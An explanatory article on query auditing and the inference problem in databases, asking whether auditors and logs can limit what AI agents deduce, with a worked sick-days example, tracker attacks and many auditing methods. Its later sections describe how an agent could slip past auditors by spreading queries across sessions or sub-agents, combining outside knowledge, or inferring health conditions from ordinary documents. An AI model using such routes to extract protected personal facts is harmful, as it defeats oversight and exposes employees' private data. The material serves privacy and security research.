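# Whether query auditing can constrain what an AI agent infers from a database

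## Queries, audit logs and the inference problem

A database is an organised store of records that a program can search, sort and count. Hospitals keep patient files in databases and employers keep payrolls in them. To get something out, a person or a program sends a query: a request that retrieves or computes something from the stored data. "Show the parking requests for May" retrieves, and "add up this year's sick days" computes. (What counts as a query in law is a matter of dispute.)

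Access control and query auditing are common safeguards for sensitive data. Access control determines which users or programs may read which data. Query auditing means checking queries, before or after the database answers them, for what they disclose individually or together. Checking past queries requires an audit log, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines as a chronological record of system activities, including who accessed the system and what operations they performed.

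Both safeguards apply to data, but a user may be able to work out a protected fact that the data doesn't contain. In database security, an inference is a conclusion about a protected fact that someone draws from data the rules let them see. Thuraisingham, Cadenhead and colleagues point out that the conclusion may depend on the retrieved data alone, or also on something the user already knew. Background knowledge is whatever the user knows apart from the database. For a language model, that includes what it learned in training.

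*NCSC Technical Report*, by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, surveyed the inference problem in the mid-1990s for the National Computer Security Center, the US Defense Department's body for computer security standards. It separates inference from direct disclosure, in which a query returns, for example, a classified figure to someone without clearance. Direct disclosure means the system has failed, and an engineer can look for the fault. With inference there may be no fault, because the leak comes from what the data mean. The main threat is an insider who is allowed to read only some of the data.

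Ashby and colleagues list eleven sorts of information that people reason from. Seven are in the database or follow from its contents, such as column names, stored values, and the fact that a value is missing. The other four are what the data mean to practitioners, specialist knowledge of the field, common knowledge, and common sense. Many researchers of the period excluded those four by assumption, which made the problem tractable. Ashby and colleagues thought a real adversary would use a good deal of all four.

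### Five employees and their paperwork

Take an invented company with five employees. Its personnel database holds one number for each, the sick days taken this year.

| Employee | Sick days |
|---|---|
| Ana | 2 |
| Ben | 9 |
| Chloe | 4 |
| Dev | 0 |
| Eve | 7 |

An analyst in the planning office is allowed to ask for the total over a group of employees but not to see any one person's figure. The analyst can also read a separate collection of rosters, canteen orders and parking requests, all free text. Nobody at the company thought of these as medical records, so the whole office can open them. The analyst is not allowed to learn anyone's medical condition.

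An analyst can get around the rule about single figures by subtracting one total from another. The analyst requests the total for all five employees, which is 22, and then the total for Ana, Chloe, Dev and Eve, which is 13. The difference, 9, is Ben's figure, though neither query was for Ben alone. A ban on queries about very small groups would not have prevented this, since the smaller group has four people. Sets of queries designed to evade such bans are called trackers. The system could refuse the query that completes the subtraction, but a refusal can itself reveal information. Background knowledge can reduce the number of queries needed. If Ana mentions having taken two days off, the analyst can work out Ben's figure from a single query for Ana and Ben's total, which is 11.

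The texts give up a different kind of secret. Suppose the collection contains these items among several hundred others:

- a roster on which Eve finishes at noon every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and makes up the hours on the other days;
- a standing canteen order from Eve with no potatoes, tomatoes or bananas, and no added salt;
- a request for a short-stay parking bay at noon on those same three days, because a relative will be collecting Eve.

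No document names an illness. But a reader may know that haemodialysis usually takes several hours, three times a week, that people with failing kidneys often have to limit potassium, and that many do not feel fit to drive after treatment. That reader will conclude that Eve is probably on dialysis.

The conclusion is only probable, since Eve might be taking a course on those afternoons and might just dislike tomatoes. The definition used by Ashby and colleagues allows for this uncertainty, as it has an unauthorised person deducing the classified information with some level of confidence, often less than 100%. A manager who half believes the conclusion can still act on it, and Eve is hardly better off if it is wrong.

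An auditor can reconstruct the inference about Ben much more easily than the one about Eve. The two queries and their answers contain everything needed to work out Ben's figure, so anyone holding the log can redo the subtraction. For Eve, the log contains three retrievals that someone reorganising lunch breaks and the car park would also make. Inferring a diagnosis from them requires medical knowledge that the company never stored. Security researchers call such a route from permitted data to a protected fact an inference channel, and only readers with the relevant knowledge can use this one.

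### Preventing, detecting, deterring

People expect three separate things of auditing, and an arrangement that manages one of them can be useless for another.

*A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2008) covers two of the three. It starts with detection, in which an auditor examines queries that the database has already answered and determines whether someone could have used the answers to learn what the disclosure policy forbids. The same techniques can sometimes be used for prevention, in which a program called an online auditor checks each query before it is answered and denies those that could lead to a breach. In the example, an online auditor would refuse to give the total for everyone but Ben once the analyst had the total for everyone, whereas with detection a reviewer would notice the pair of totals a month later.

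Detection comes after Ben's figure has leaked, but it still has some value because the company learns what leaked and to whom. Similarly, the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) says that even when a break-in succeeds, the audit trail helps in assessing the damage.

The 1987 guide also describes auditing as a deterrent, but only to people who know that the audit exists and that somebody is actively using it. A 1997 NIST bulletin repeats the expectation that users are less likely to try to get around security policy if they know a log will record the attempt. Neither document provides measurements of this effect.

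*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial of 444 staff at a large academic medical centre whom the monitoring system had caught opening patient records without permission. That same night, 219 of them received an email saying that the system had identified them and that such access violated privacy. The other 225 received nothing. Over the seven months of the trial, 4 of the warned employees (2%) opened records without permission again, compared with 90 of the others (40%). The hospital held back all discipline until the trial was over, so the difference came from the email and whatever the staff feared might follow it.

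That effect is large, but it comes from being caught and told so. The monitoring system flagged both groups alike, but silent logging did not stop the unwarned staff, who went back 326 times in total, nearly always to the record of the same patient. The trial cannot show how many other employees stayed away from the start because they knew of the system, which is the effect the older guidance describes. It also provides no evidence about software. If an AI agent reads the records, the obvious person to deter is whoever gave it the task.

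Every offence in the trial involved someone opening a record they had no legitimate reason to open, which a monitoring system can detect. The same system would miss the analyst who works out that Eve is on dialysis, because the analyst never opens a forbidden document.

### Where the log stops

At the basic level of assurance, the 1987 guide requires each audit trail entry to record the date and time, the user on whose behalf the program was acting, the type of event, whether it succeeded, and the name of the object that the user opened or deleted. An entry for the planning analyst would look something like "10:02, analyst 14, read, success, canteen orders", with similar entries for the rosters and the parking requests.

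The central difficulty for query auditing is that a log records retrieval, but the inference someone wants to prevent happens afterward, in a person's head or in a model's context. The context is the text available to the model when it produces an answer.

The guide's stated purpose is broader than its list of required fields. It quotes an objective under which authorised staff must be able to audit any action that could lead to sensitive information being generated, accessed or released. On a natural reading, working out that Eve is on dialysis generates sensitive information. Yet the required fields describe users and stored objects, and none records what a user infers. The audit trail can capture the conclusion only once it is expressed in some form. The same rules require an entry whenever the system produces printed output.

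An AI agent's log can contain less than this. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query's arguments and the data returned. In the paper's terms, the action is covered but not recoverable, meaning that it appears in the record but cannot be reconstructed. With such a log, an auditor could not even redo the subtraction that exposed Ben. Recording the missing fields is therefore worthwhile and would settle Ben's case. In Eve's case, it would establish only which texts the agent had received.

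*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ends a laboratory exercise with the statement that "an inference that is not traced cannot be found." In the exercise, readers audit the action log of a simulated agent that has guessed people's sex and may have treated some of them worse because of those guesses. The guesses appear in the reasoning trace, the text in which the model works through its task, so readers can compare them with the outcomes. A log of database calls alone would not have included the guesses.

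### What an AI agent changes

Human analysts could always draw such inferences. Ashby and colleagues say that most people make inferences every day, and that artificial intelligence researchers, unlike security people, count the ability to infer new facts as a goal. A curious colleague with a relative on dialysis might have worked out Eve's situation from the canteen order alone. If query auditing cannot stop that colleague, it is fair to ask why an agent should be treated separately.

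An AI agent here means a language model that plans and carries out a task by calling tools such as a database. Official and commercial descriptions are broadly similar. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools, possibly with several sub-agents under common direction. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". The output of a tool, which can be a few selected passages or a whole collection, goes into the model's context.

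The plainest difference between an AI agent and a human reader is reading speed. Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic released in November 2026, can hold a million tokens in its context (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, equates that to about 1,500 A4 pages, which a person would need 50 hours to read at two minutes a page. Much of the privacy that employees have in a company of five thousand depends on nobody having time to compare everyone's canteen orders with everyone's parking requests. They would have less of this protection in a company of five, where a colleague might happen to see all of another employee's paperwork. An agent can remove the protection by reading only documents that were already open to the office.

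Inference also depends on breadth of knowledge. The inference about Eve requires knowing about kidney diets, which a planning analyst may not. Another might depend on knowing the side effects of a drug, or which clinic is at the end of a certain bus route. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that the model scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many academic disciplines. That score reflects both what the model learned in training and what it could look up or compute, but the distinction matters little to the auditor, because an agent in an office would often have tools too. A company can roughly guess what its analyst knows about medicine, but it is safer to assume that a model of this kind knows the relevant fact.

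The number of questions an agent can ask may matter most for a log. Once a text is in its context, the agent can ask any number of questions about it, such as who has a chronic illness, who is pregnant or who has stopped ordering wine, without querying the database again. The database's log contains the same three retrievals whether the agent asked one question or a thousand.

Extra questions are also cheap. Anthropic lets customers store a text that the model has already processed and reuse it at a discount. Its *Claude Platform* page lists $10 per million tokens for storing a text with Fable 5.2 and $0.20 per million for each rereading. For a collection of nearly a million tokens, storage and rereading would cost about $30 for a hundred questions. A separate question about each of 5,000 employees would cost about $1,000, whereas an employer would not pay a person to go through the collection's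 1,500 pages 5,000 times. These figures exclude the charge for the answers.

These advantages have limits. Anthropic reports that every model recalls information less accurately as its context fills up, though the size of the decline varies, so an agent given 1,500 pages may miss the one parking request that matters. Dividing the pages among sub-agents gives each less to read, but the roster and the canteen order may then go to different sub-agents, so that no single sub-agent sees both.

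In one respect, the agent is easier to audit than the colleague. Nobody can record what the colleague thought between the canteen order and the gossip about Eve, but whoever runs the agent can store the model's context and the reasoning it writes out before answering, since both are text. The database's own log will contain neither, and the written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

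## Auditors that decide whether to answer a statistical query

The planning analyst already has the total of 22 for all five employees. When the analyst asks for the total without Ben, an online auditor has to decide whether the database may answer. Computer scientists have worked on that decision since the 1970s and have a good solution for sum queries. The solution is interesting for AI agents because it relies on algebra, so it holds however clever the reader is. However, its assumptions about who is asking and what they already know fit agents poorly.

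### Limits on group size and overlap

The oldest defence is to refuse totals for small groups and, because of subtractions like the analyst's, for very large ones too. In *The Tracker*, Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) describe this limit for a database of n people, where the system answers only if the group has at least k and at most n − k members. With k = 2 in the five-person company, both of the analyst's original requests fail because they cover five people and four. But the limit allows requests for Ana, Ben and Chloe, who have 15 days between them, and for Ana and Chloe, who have 6. Subtracting the second total from the first again gives Ben's 9 days.

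The padding group, here Ana and Chloe, is an individual tracker. To build one, the reader splits a description that fits only the target into two parts, A and B, then asks about everyone who fits A and everyone who fits A but not B. Denning and colleagues use an invented college of twelve people, in which Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. The women earn $90,000 in total, and the women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so Dodd earns the difference, $15,000. Each group has at least four members.

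A general tracker works against everyone in the database, whereas an individual tracker works against only one person. It is any group T with at least 2k and at most n − 2k members. To find Dodd's salary, the reader asks for the total salary of T with Dodd added, then the total for everyone outside T with Dodd added. Together the two answers count everyone once and Dodd one extra time, so subtracting the grand total leaves Dodd's salary. If the system refuses to give the grand total, the reader can get it by adding the total for T to the total for everyone else. In the college example, the men can serve as T, and the calculation is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

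General trackers are easy to find by guessing. Denning and colleagues cite work by Jan Schlörer showing that often more than 99% of the possible groups will serve when the values in each category are equally common. Individual trackers take more effort. In a medical database that Schlörer examined, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients, and someone who knows ten characteristics may need up to 1,024 queries to find a split that works. An agent can automate those queries, which were tedious to enter at a 1979 terminal. Raising k helps little. General trackers stop working once k passes a quarter of n, but a related method using two groups works until k reaches a third of n, when the system refuses about two-thirds of all group sizes.

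A tracker needs two groups that share nearly all their members, so the next idea is to limit the overlap. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, suppose that every query sums exactly k people, that no two queries share more than r of them, and that the reader knows l of the values beforehand. They prove that working out a new value takes at least

1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

queries. The argument is a count. Unless the reader already knows a person's figure, that person has to appear in at least two queries, or nothing will cancel the figure out; the target is the one exception. The first query brings in k people, at most l + 1 of whom need no cancelling, and each later query can repeat only r of the others. With groups of 100, an overlap of 10 and no prior knowledge, the formula gives 10.9, so the reader needs at least 11 queries. Someone who already knows 49 of the figures might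 need only 6.

Even a person could ask that few queries. The formula is a lower bound, so a real attack may take more, but when the permitted overlap is one, Dobkin and colleagues give an attack that needs only 2k − 1 queries in a large enough database. The five-person company is large enough for groups of two, which take three queries. Together, Ana and Ben have 11 days, Ben and Chloe have 13, and Ana and Chloe have 6. Adding the first and third totals and subtracting the second gives 4, which is twice Ana's figure.

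Strict overlap limits protect some databases completely. By the same counting argument, with groups of 100 and an overlap of at most one person, no series of sums can expose anyone in a database of fewer than 5,050 people. But the limit also prevents users from comparing a department with the women in it, and statistical databases are meant for such comparisons. Dorothy Denning (1980), in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, adds that no efficient way to enforce the limit was known, because the program might have to compare each new group with every earlier one. Denning proposed computing each statistic from a random sample of the group instead of giving exact answers. This was a step toward methods that add noise, which are vulnerable to reconstruction from many noisy answers.

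### Sums as rows of a matrix

Query size and overlap are crude measures of what the answers determine when combined. Chin and Özsoyoğlu (1982) compute this directly in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*. Their method, Audit Expert, represents each sum as a row of 0s and 1s with one column per person. If the columns are Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eve, the total for everyone is (1 1 1 1 1) and the total without Ben is (1 0 1 1 1).

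Someone who has the answers to several rows can add, subtract and scale those answers to work out the answer to any row that the same operations produce from the original rows. The set of all such rows is called the row space. A single person's figure corresponds to a unit vector, a row with one 1 and 0s elsewhere; Ben's is (0 1 0 0 0). The auditor refuses a query if answering it would bring anyone's unit vector into the row space.

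It does not need to try out combinations. It keeps the answered rows in reduced form, using the elimination method that schools teach for simultaneous equations, until each row starts with a 1 in a column where all the other rows have 0. Any unit vector in the row space then appears as a row of its own. Adding a query takes a number of steps that grows at most with the square of the number of people. Here is a run on the example:

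| Request | Reduced matrix if answered | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | (1 1 0 0 0) | answers 11 |
| Ben, Chloe | (1 0 −1 0 0), (0 1 1 0 0) | answers 13 |
| Ana, Chloe | (1 0 0 0 0), (0 1 0 0 0), (0 0 1 0 0) | refuses |
| All five | (1 0 0 1 1), (0 1 0 −1 −1), (0 0 1 1 1) | answers 22 |
| All but Ben | (1 0 0 0 0), (0 1 0 0 0), (0 0 1 0 0), (0 0 0 1 1) | refuses |
| Ana, Chloe, Dev | (1 0 0 0 −1), (0 1 0 0 1), (0 0 1 0 −1), (0 0 0 1 2) | answers 6 |

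The third request is the attack that the overlap limit failed to stop, and the fifth is the analyst's original subtraction. The auditor detects both with the same test. After the sixth request, it has answered four independent sums over five people. A fifth would reveal everyone's figure, so it can answer no more independent sums. In general, such an auditor can answer at most n − 1 independent sums about n people, plus any that follow from those.

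A reader who has only these sums cannot determine any of the five employees' figures, because infinitely many sets of figures fit the four answers, and each employee's figure varies among them. A language model with a million tokens of context is no better able to pick the right set than a human clerk.

Computing time used to be an obstacle to auditing. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* notes that Audit Expert, run query by query, was considered suitable only for small databases. This is mostly no longer a problem, since the matrix for 5,000 employees has at most 25 million entries, which an ordinary computer handles easily. Refusals need not be a great nuisance either. In *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found that a sum auditor refuses few queries when the database is large.

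### Whole numbers and yes/no values

Audit Expert protects exact values, and it treats those values as arbitrary numbers. Sick days are whole numbers and cannot be negative. With that in mind, only three sets of figures fit the four answers in the run above:

| Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

So the auditor applied its rule correctly, but the analyst still knows that Ben missed between 9 and 11 days and Eve between 5 and 7. That is precise enough for a manager looking for people who are often ill. The auditor could instead compute the lowest and highest value each person might have and refuse when the range gets too narrow. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* reports that existing methods for such range-based rules take too much time and memory, so it treats the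 task as a linear programming problem, a standard kind of optimisation.

Yes/no values are easier to infer than values that can be any number. An example adapted from Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, shows why. Suppose a database records who has asked for a medical exemption from night shifts. It reports that one person has asked among Ana, Ben and Chloe, one among Ben and Dev, and one among Ana and Dev. An auditor that allows any number as a value would conclude that these counts expose nobody. But if Dev had not asked, then both Ana and Ben must have, and the first count would be at least two. So Dev has asked, Ana and Ben have not, and the one request in the first group must be Chloe's.

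Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000) that deciding whether a set of counts determines anyone's yes/no value is coNP-complete. Every known method can therefore take time that grows exponentially with the number of people, and a fast general method would settle the P versus NP problem. This result concerns the worst case, and good solvers can handle many ordinary cases. But the reader chooses which queries the auditor must check, and an agent can write thousands of difficult ones.

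Kleinberg and colleagues also give a quick, conservative test, which checks whether each person has a counterpart with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two values would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers cannot reveal either value. An auditor that answers only when everyone has such a counterpart never exposes anyone through its answers, although it refuses some harmless queries. But the auditor must look at the true values to apply the test, so its refusals can reveal information.

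### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose the database also reports the largest figure in a group. An analyst asks for the largest figure among Ana, Ben and Chloe and gets 9. The analyst then asks for the larger of Ana's and Chloe's figures. The true answer is 4, and giving it would show that the 9 belongs to Ben, so the auditor refuses. If the true answer had been 9, the auditor could have given it safely, because Ben's figure could then be anything up to 9.

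If the auditor refuses only in the dangerous case, an analyst who knows this rule can conclude from a refusal that the larger of Ana's and Chloe's figures is below 9, so Ben has 9. Keeping the rule secret would help only until somebody guessed it.

A refusal can even do more damage than an ordinary answer. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, the database gives the total of three values as 15 and then refuses to give the largest. Giving the largest would expose someone only if all three values were 5, so the refusal reveals that they are. In another of Nissim's examples, values lie between 0 and 100, and the database must not reveal any of them to within 1. It refuses to give the total of the first two, which means both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. It then gives the total of the second and third as 50. The second value therefore can't be near 100, so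 it must be near 0, and the third must be between 49 and 50, even though the database never refused a query about the third.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed the remedy in *Simulatable auditing*. An auditor is simulatable if it decides using only the past queries, the past answers and the new query, and never the true answer to the new query. The querier has all of this information and could run the same program to predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the data. Audit Expert is already simulatable because its elimination works on the rows and ignores the answers. An auditor of largest values must be changed to refuse whenever any answer consistent with the past queries and answers would expose somebody, even if the true answer would not.

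As a result, a simulatable auditor refuses many queries whose answers would be harmless. After the analyst learns that the largest figure among Ana, Ben and Chloe is 9, there are 25 other groups of two or more employees to ask about. If the figures could be any number, the auditor has to refuse 20 of them. For example, it refuses the group of everyone but Eve because an answer above 9 could only be Dev's. With the company's actual figures, only 4 of those 20 answers would have exposed anyone, those for the groups that include Ana and Chloe but not Ben. Queries for sums don't cause these unnecessary refusals. For a database that mixes sums with largest and smallest values, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes an auditor whose refusals are also safe.

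Kenthapadi and colleagues also have a probabilistic version, which covers the case where a reader becomes nearly certain of a figure. The designer starts with a probability distribution over possible data, representing the reader's initial beliefs. A breach occurs when the answers change the probability that someone's figure lies in a given range by more than a set factor. On each request, the auditor generates many random datasets that fit the past answers, computes the answer each would give, and checks whether that answer would cause a breach. It refuses if more than a small share of them would. It does not consult the real data when deciding. This keeps the chance of a breach over a fixed number of queries below a chosen level. Such an auditor would probably have refused before the analyst narrowed Ben's figure to three possible values. The guarantee depends, however, on the starting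 distribution the designer chooses.

### Sessions, sub-agents and outside knowledge

An auditor can only handle the types of query, and combinations of types, that its designers have analysed. In Nissim's example with 15, a total and a maximum can each be harmless but together reveal three values. An agent that can write requests in a general query language such as SQL will soon produce some that no auditor of this kind can analyse. The company can prevent this by giving the agent a tool that computes only sums, to which the algebra applies in full. This restriction may matter little for routine reporting. However, it doesn't limit what the agent infers from the rosters and canteen orders, because no matrix has rows for them.

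The auditor also needs the reader's complete history. If the system files that history by session, an agent can get 22 in one session and 13 in the next, because the auditor finds an empty matrix both times and answers. The model doesn't need to remember the first answer, since the software around it can save that answer to a file. Filing the history under the person or organisation the agent works for would close this gap. Companies can also make the opposite mistake and combine the histories of different people. If fifty employees share one agent with one database account, the auditor refuses some of the accountant's queries because of what the planning analyst asked last week.

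Pooled answers are harder for an auditor to handle. An auditor that kept a separate history for each user could never stop two colleagues from comparing answers, but the colleagues had to find each other and trust each other to keep quiet. Sub-agents report to the lead agent as part of their job. If one asks for the total of all five and another asks for the total without Ben, each under its own account, the lead agent gets Ben's value by subtraction in the course of its work, quite possibly without anyone having intended an attack.

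The company could audit all its readers as if they were one. The limit of n − 1 independent sums would then apply to everyone together, which means four sums in a company of five and 4,999 in a company of 5,000. Human analysts might take years to use up 4,999 sums, but an agent could do it overnight, and the database would then refuse everyone else any new total. Refusals also become harder to predict. An analyst who has asked for nothing yet and is refused the total for everyone except Ben may infer that a colleague has the total for everyone. With sums, this reveals only what others have asked, but if an auditor's decisions depend on past answers, a refusal may also reveal something about those answers.

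A fixed list of permitted statistics avoids most of this. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* recommends running Audit Expert in a static mode, with the answerable queries chosen in advance, mainly because this takes much less time and storage. If the whole list is safe for one reader to hold, it also doesn't matter how many of an agent's sessions or sub-agents collect it. However, the agent can't ask for a total that nobody thought of beforehand, and for some tasks that ability was the reason for using an agent.

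None of these arrangements accounts for what an analyst knows from elsewhere unless somebody enters it into the auditor. If the analyst knows that Ana took two days, the company can enter (1 0 0 0 0) as a row, and the auditor will then refuse the total for Ana and Ben. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* represents the analyst's beliefs as a probability distribution and refuses a query if, for any possible value of the secret, the answer would make the analyst too certain about it. It acknowledges that precise tracking is impractical when there are many possible values and complex sequences of queries. With a language model, nobody can write down even the distribution for the employees before the first query, let alone account for what the model has since picked up from other documents.

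An agent can also gain outside knowledge by watching the data change over time. Denning and colleagues assume that nobody updates the records while the reader is making queries. An agent that requests the same total every morning will see it rise from 22 to 23 the day after Ben stays at home, and an auditor that treats the repeated request as the same row will not flag it.

The four sums that the auditor answered in the run above are one fact short of determining all five values, and that fact can come from outside the database. Suppose a roster that the whole office can open shows that Dev worked every scheduled day. Dev's value is then 0, and the sums give Ana 2, Ben 9, Chloe 4 and Eve 7. The auditor checked all four sums correctly, but access to the roster did not go through it.

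## Searching a query log for improper disclosure

The sum auditor had to decide on each query before anyone knew what the analyst would combine it with. A log audit begins after someone suspects that protected data has leaked. A reviewer then searches the past queries for those that could have disclosed it.

*Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database* (Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues, 2004) describes a method that later researchers have built on. A Hippocratic database is designed around ten privacy principles, one of which is that it can verify it has followed its own disclosure policy. In the paper's example, Alice has a blood test at a company, Healthco, and then starts receiving advertisements for a diabetes test. She wants to know who Healthco shared her information with, and US health privacy law lets patients ask.

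### From a complaint to a list of queries

In normal operation, the system saves the text of every query with the time, the user and the stated purpose. It doesn't save the answers, partly because that would slow it down and partly because an answer such as an average doesn't show whose data went into it. Whenever someone changes a record, the database also writes the new version to a backlog table, so a reviewer can rebuild the data as they stood at any past moment. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, the backlog made updating a whole table about ten times slower. Reading was barely slower, since the system only had to log the query's text.

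To start an audit, the reviewer writes an audit expression, which looks like a query but specifies the protected data, for example "disease, for anyone living in ZIP code 95120". It can also cover a specific time period and list the permitted recipients and purposes of disclosure.

Four filters that take little compute then remove most of the log. They remove a query if it doesn't use the protected columns, if it ran outside the period, or if its purpose and recipient were allowed. They also remove a query if its conditions contradict the expression, since a query about people over 40, for example, can't have disclosed the record of someone under 20. For each remaining query, the system rebuilds the data as they were when the query ran and checks whether the answer depended on a protected record.

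### The indispensable-record test

Let D be the database when the query ran, Q(D) the query's answer, and D − t the same database without record t. The record t is indispensable to the query if

Q(D) ≠ Q(D − t)

A query is suspicious if it uses all the columns named in the audit expression and some record is indispensable to both. A column counts as used even if it appears only in a condition. For example, a query for the addresses of diabetes patients is suspicious under the ZIP code expression if any of those patients lives in 95120, because anyone who sees that patient's address on the list learns that the patient has diabetes.

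In the five-person company, suppose a manager remarks in a meeting that Eve has been off sick for seven days. Managers may not see individual figures, but payroll staff can query the table freely, so one of them may have passed it on. The audit expression is "sick days, for Eve", and the reviewer tests each logged query with and without Eve's record:

| Logged query | Answer | Answer without Eve's record | Result |
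|---|---|---|---|
| Names of staff with more than 6 sick days | Ben, Eve | Ben | suspicious |
| Names of staff with more than 8 sick days | Ben | Ben | cleared |
| Number of staff with no sick days | 1 | 1 | cleared |
| The whole table | five rows | four rows | suspicious |

If the first query ran in March, when Eve had taken only three days, its answer did not include her. An auditor who skipped the rebuilding step and tested the query on today's data would suspect the wrong person.

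The second query did disclose something about Eve, since anyone who saw Ben's name alone could infer that she had taken eight days or fewer. The test also handles the planning analyst's subtraction badly. An audit for Ben's figure flags the total for all five employees, because removing Ben lowers it from 22 to 13. It clears the total for the other four, even though that query completed the subtraction. Agrawal and colleagues exclude such cases by judging each query in isolation and assuming that the user has no outside knowledge.

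Averages need a special rule. Ana, Chloe and Dev took 2, 4 and 0 days, an average of 2, and the average is still 2 without Ana. Comparing the two averages would wrongly suggest that the database had not used Ana's figure. Agrawal and colleagues instead test a version of the query that lists the figures without averaging them. That list changes when Ana's row is removed.

*Auditing Queries Using Query Differentials*, a Microsoft patent application by Ramamurthy and Shiriraghav (2012), keeps the plain comparison because it works for queries of any form. It also describes a way to exploit the comparison, adapted here to sick days. A user who guesses that Eve took seven days asks for the sum of everyone's days after subtracting 7 from each person's figure, which is −13. The same sum without Eve is also −13, so the guess was right. The comparison clears both queries because Eve's record contributed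 zero to the first sum and wasn't in the second. If Eve had taken six days, the comparison would have flagged the first query. Ramamurthy and Shiriraghav conclude that a user who doesn't already know the figure always risks detection. This risk is smaller for sick days, which have few plausible values, than for the credit ratings in their example.

### Records that could have mattered

Agrawal and colleagues' test depends on what the database actually held, whereas the test in *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange* (Miklau and Suciu, 2004) uses every database that could have existed. A record is critical to a query if removing it from at least one possible database changes the answer. A record giving Eve nine sick days is critical both to the query for names with more than eight sick days and to the secret, Eve's figure, even though no such record exists. Miklau and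 Suciu's test therefore flags this query, which Agrawal and colleagues' test cleared.

Behind it is a standard borrowed from cryptography, called perfect secrecy. Let S be the secret and V the answers that the user receives. The secret is secure if, for every possible value s and every possible set of answers v,

P(S = s) = P(S = s, given V = v)

so that the answers leave the user's odds exactly where they were. Miklau and Suciu prove that this holds for every probability distribution in their model if and only if the secret and the answers have no critical record in common. The reviewer doesn't need to estimate any probabilities, only to compare the wording of the queries. A quick version of the comparison works for most practical cases, at the price of some false alarms.

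The theorem implies that if a secret is secure against each of several answers separately, it is secure against all of them together. This would be valuable with AI agents, because sub-agents would learn nothing more about the secret by pooling their answers. The company would not need to know which of them report to the same lead agent.

But very few queries meet this standard. Employees' phone numbers do not stay perfectly secret even if a query returns only names, because the list hints at how many records there are. The model also assumes that records are independent of one another. Miklau and Suciu show that if a user knows the size of the table, which breaks this assumption, no query is secure with respect to any other, except trivial queries whose answer is always the same. Everybody in a company of five, for example, knows the size of the staff table. Miklau and Suciu acknowledge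 that their standard rejects disclosures that people accept in practice, and they propose measuring how much an answer improves a user's guess.

The general problem is also hard to compute. Miklau and Suciu placed it in a class thought to be harder than NP-complete problems. *A Note on the Hardness of the Critical Tuple Problem* (Kostylev, 2018) reports a fundamental error in their proof of this hardness, but nobody had found a faster method.

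### Batches of queries

In *Auditing SQL Queries* (2008), Motwani, Nabar and Thomas look for tests between these two and apply them to batches of queries. Suppose the sick-day table also has staff numbers, and the audit expression names two columns, name and sick days. A payroll clerk asks for the name of employee number 5 and then, in a separate query, for the sick days of employee number 5. Neither query uses both protected columns, so the 2004 method discards each query at the first filter.

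Goyal, Gupta and Gupta compare the competing definitions in *A Unified Audit Expression Model for Auditing SQL Queries*. Under one of these, semantic suspicion, a batch of queries is suspicious if some of the queries share an indispensable record with the audit expression and together use all the protected columns. The clerk's two queries meet the first condition because Eve's record is indispensable to each, and they also meet the second.

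Weak syntactic suspicion is stricter. It flags a batch if the queries together use at least one protected column and would share such a record in some possible database. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2007) had shown that an earlier syntactic definition was NP-hard to check, but Motwani and colleagues found an efficient way to apply this one to a large class of queries. The efficient test can also run before the database answers. Because it never consults the actual data, its refusals reveal nothing about that data, as with the simulatable auditors of statistical queries.

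None of this would detect the subtraction that exposed Ben, because the definitions cover only queries that select and combine records. Both the Goyal and the Miklau papers leave totals and averages to research on statistical databases. A company that allows both kinds of query needs both kinds of auditor, though neither would have detected the roster.

### Asking why someone opened a record

A hospital can usually find out easily who opened a patient's record, because the application logs the user and the patient by name. It is harder to decide which of those users had a reason to open it. Hospitals give access to many more staff than will ever need it, because medical students may change departments every week and wrongly refusing a doctor access can harm a patient.

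*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) starts from the idea that the reason for most accesses is already somewhere in the database. If Dr Dave opened Alice's record and the appointments table shows that she saw him that day, the appointment explains the access. Formally, an explanation is a path that runs from the patient in the log entry, through other tables, and back to the user in the same entry. An appointment between Alice and another doctor doesn't explain Dr Dave's access unless something in the database links the two doctors. A reviewer can write such a path once, as a template, and run it over the entire log.

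They tried this on a week of accesses at the University of Michigan Health System, in which 12,000 users opened the records of 124,000 patients about 4.5 million times. The first templates covered appointments, visits and documents, plus repeat accesses, where the same user had opened the same patient's record before. Together these explained 90% of the log, but most of the log was repeat accesses. When a user opened a patient's record for the first time, appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of cases, largely because the hospital books appointments with doctors and not with the nurses who work alongside them.

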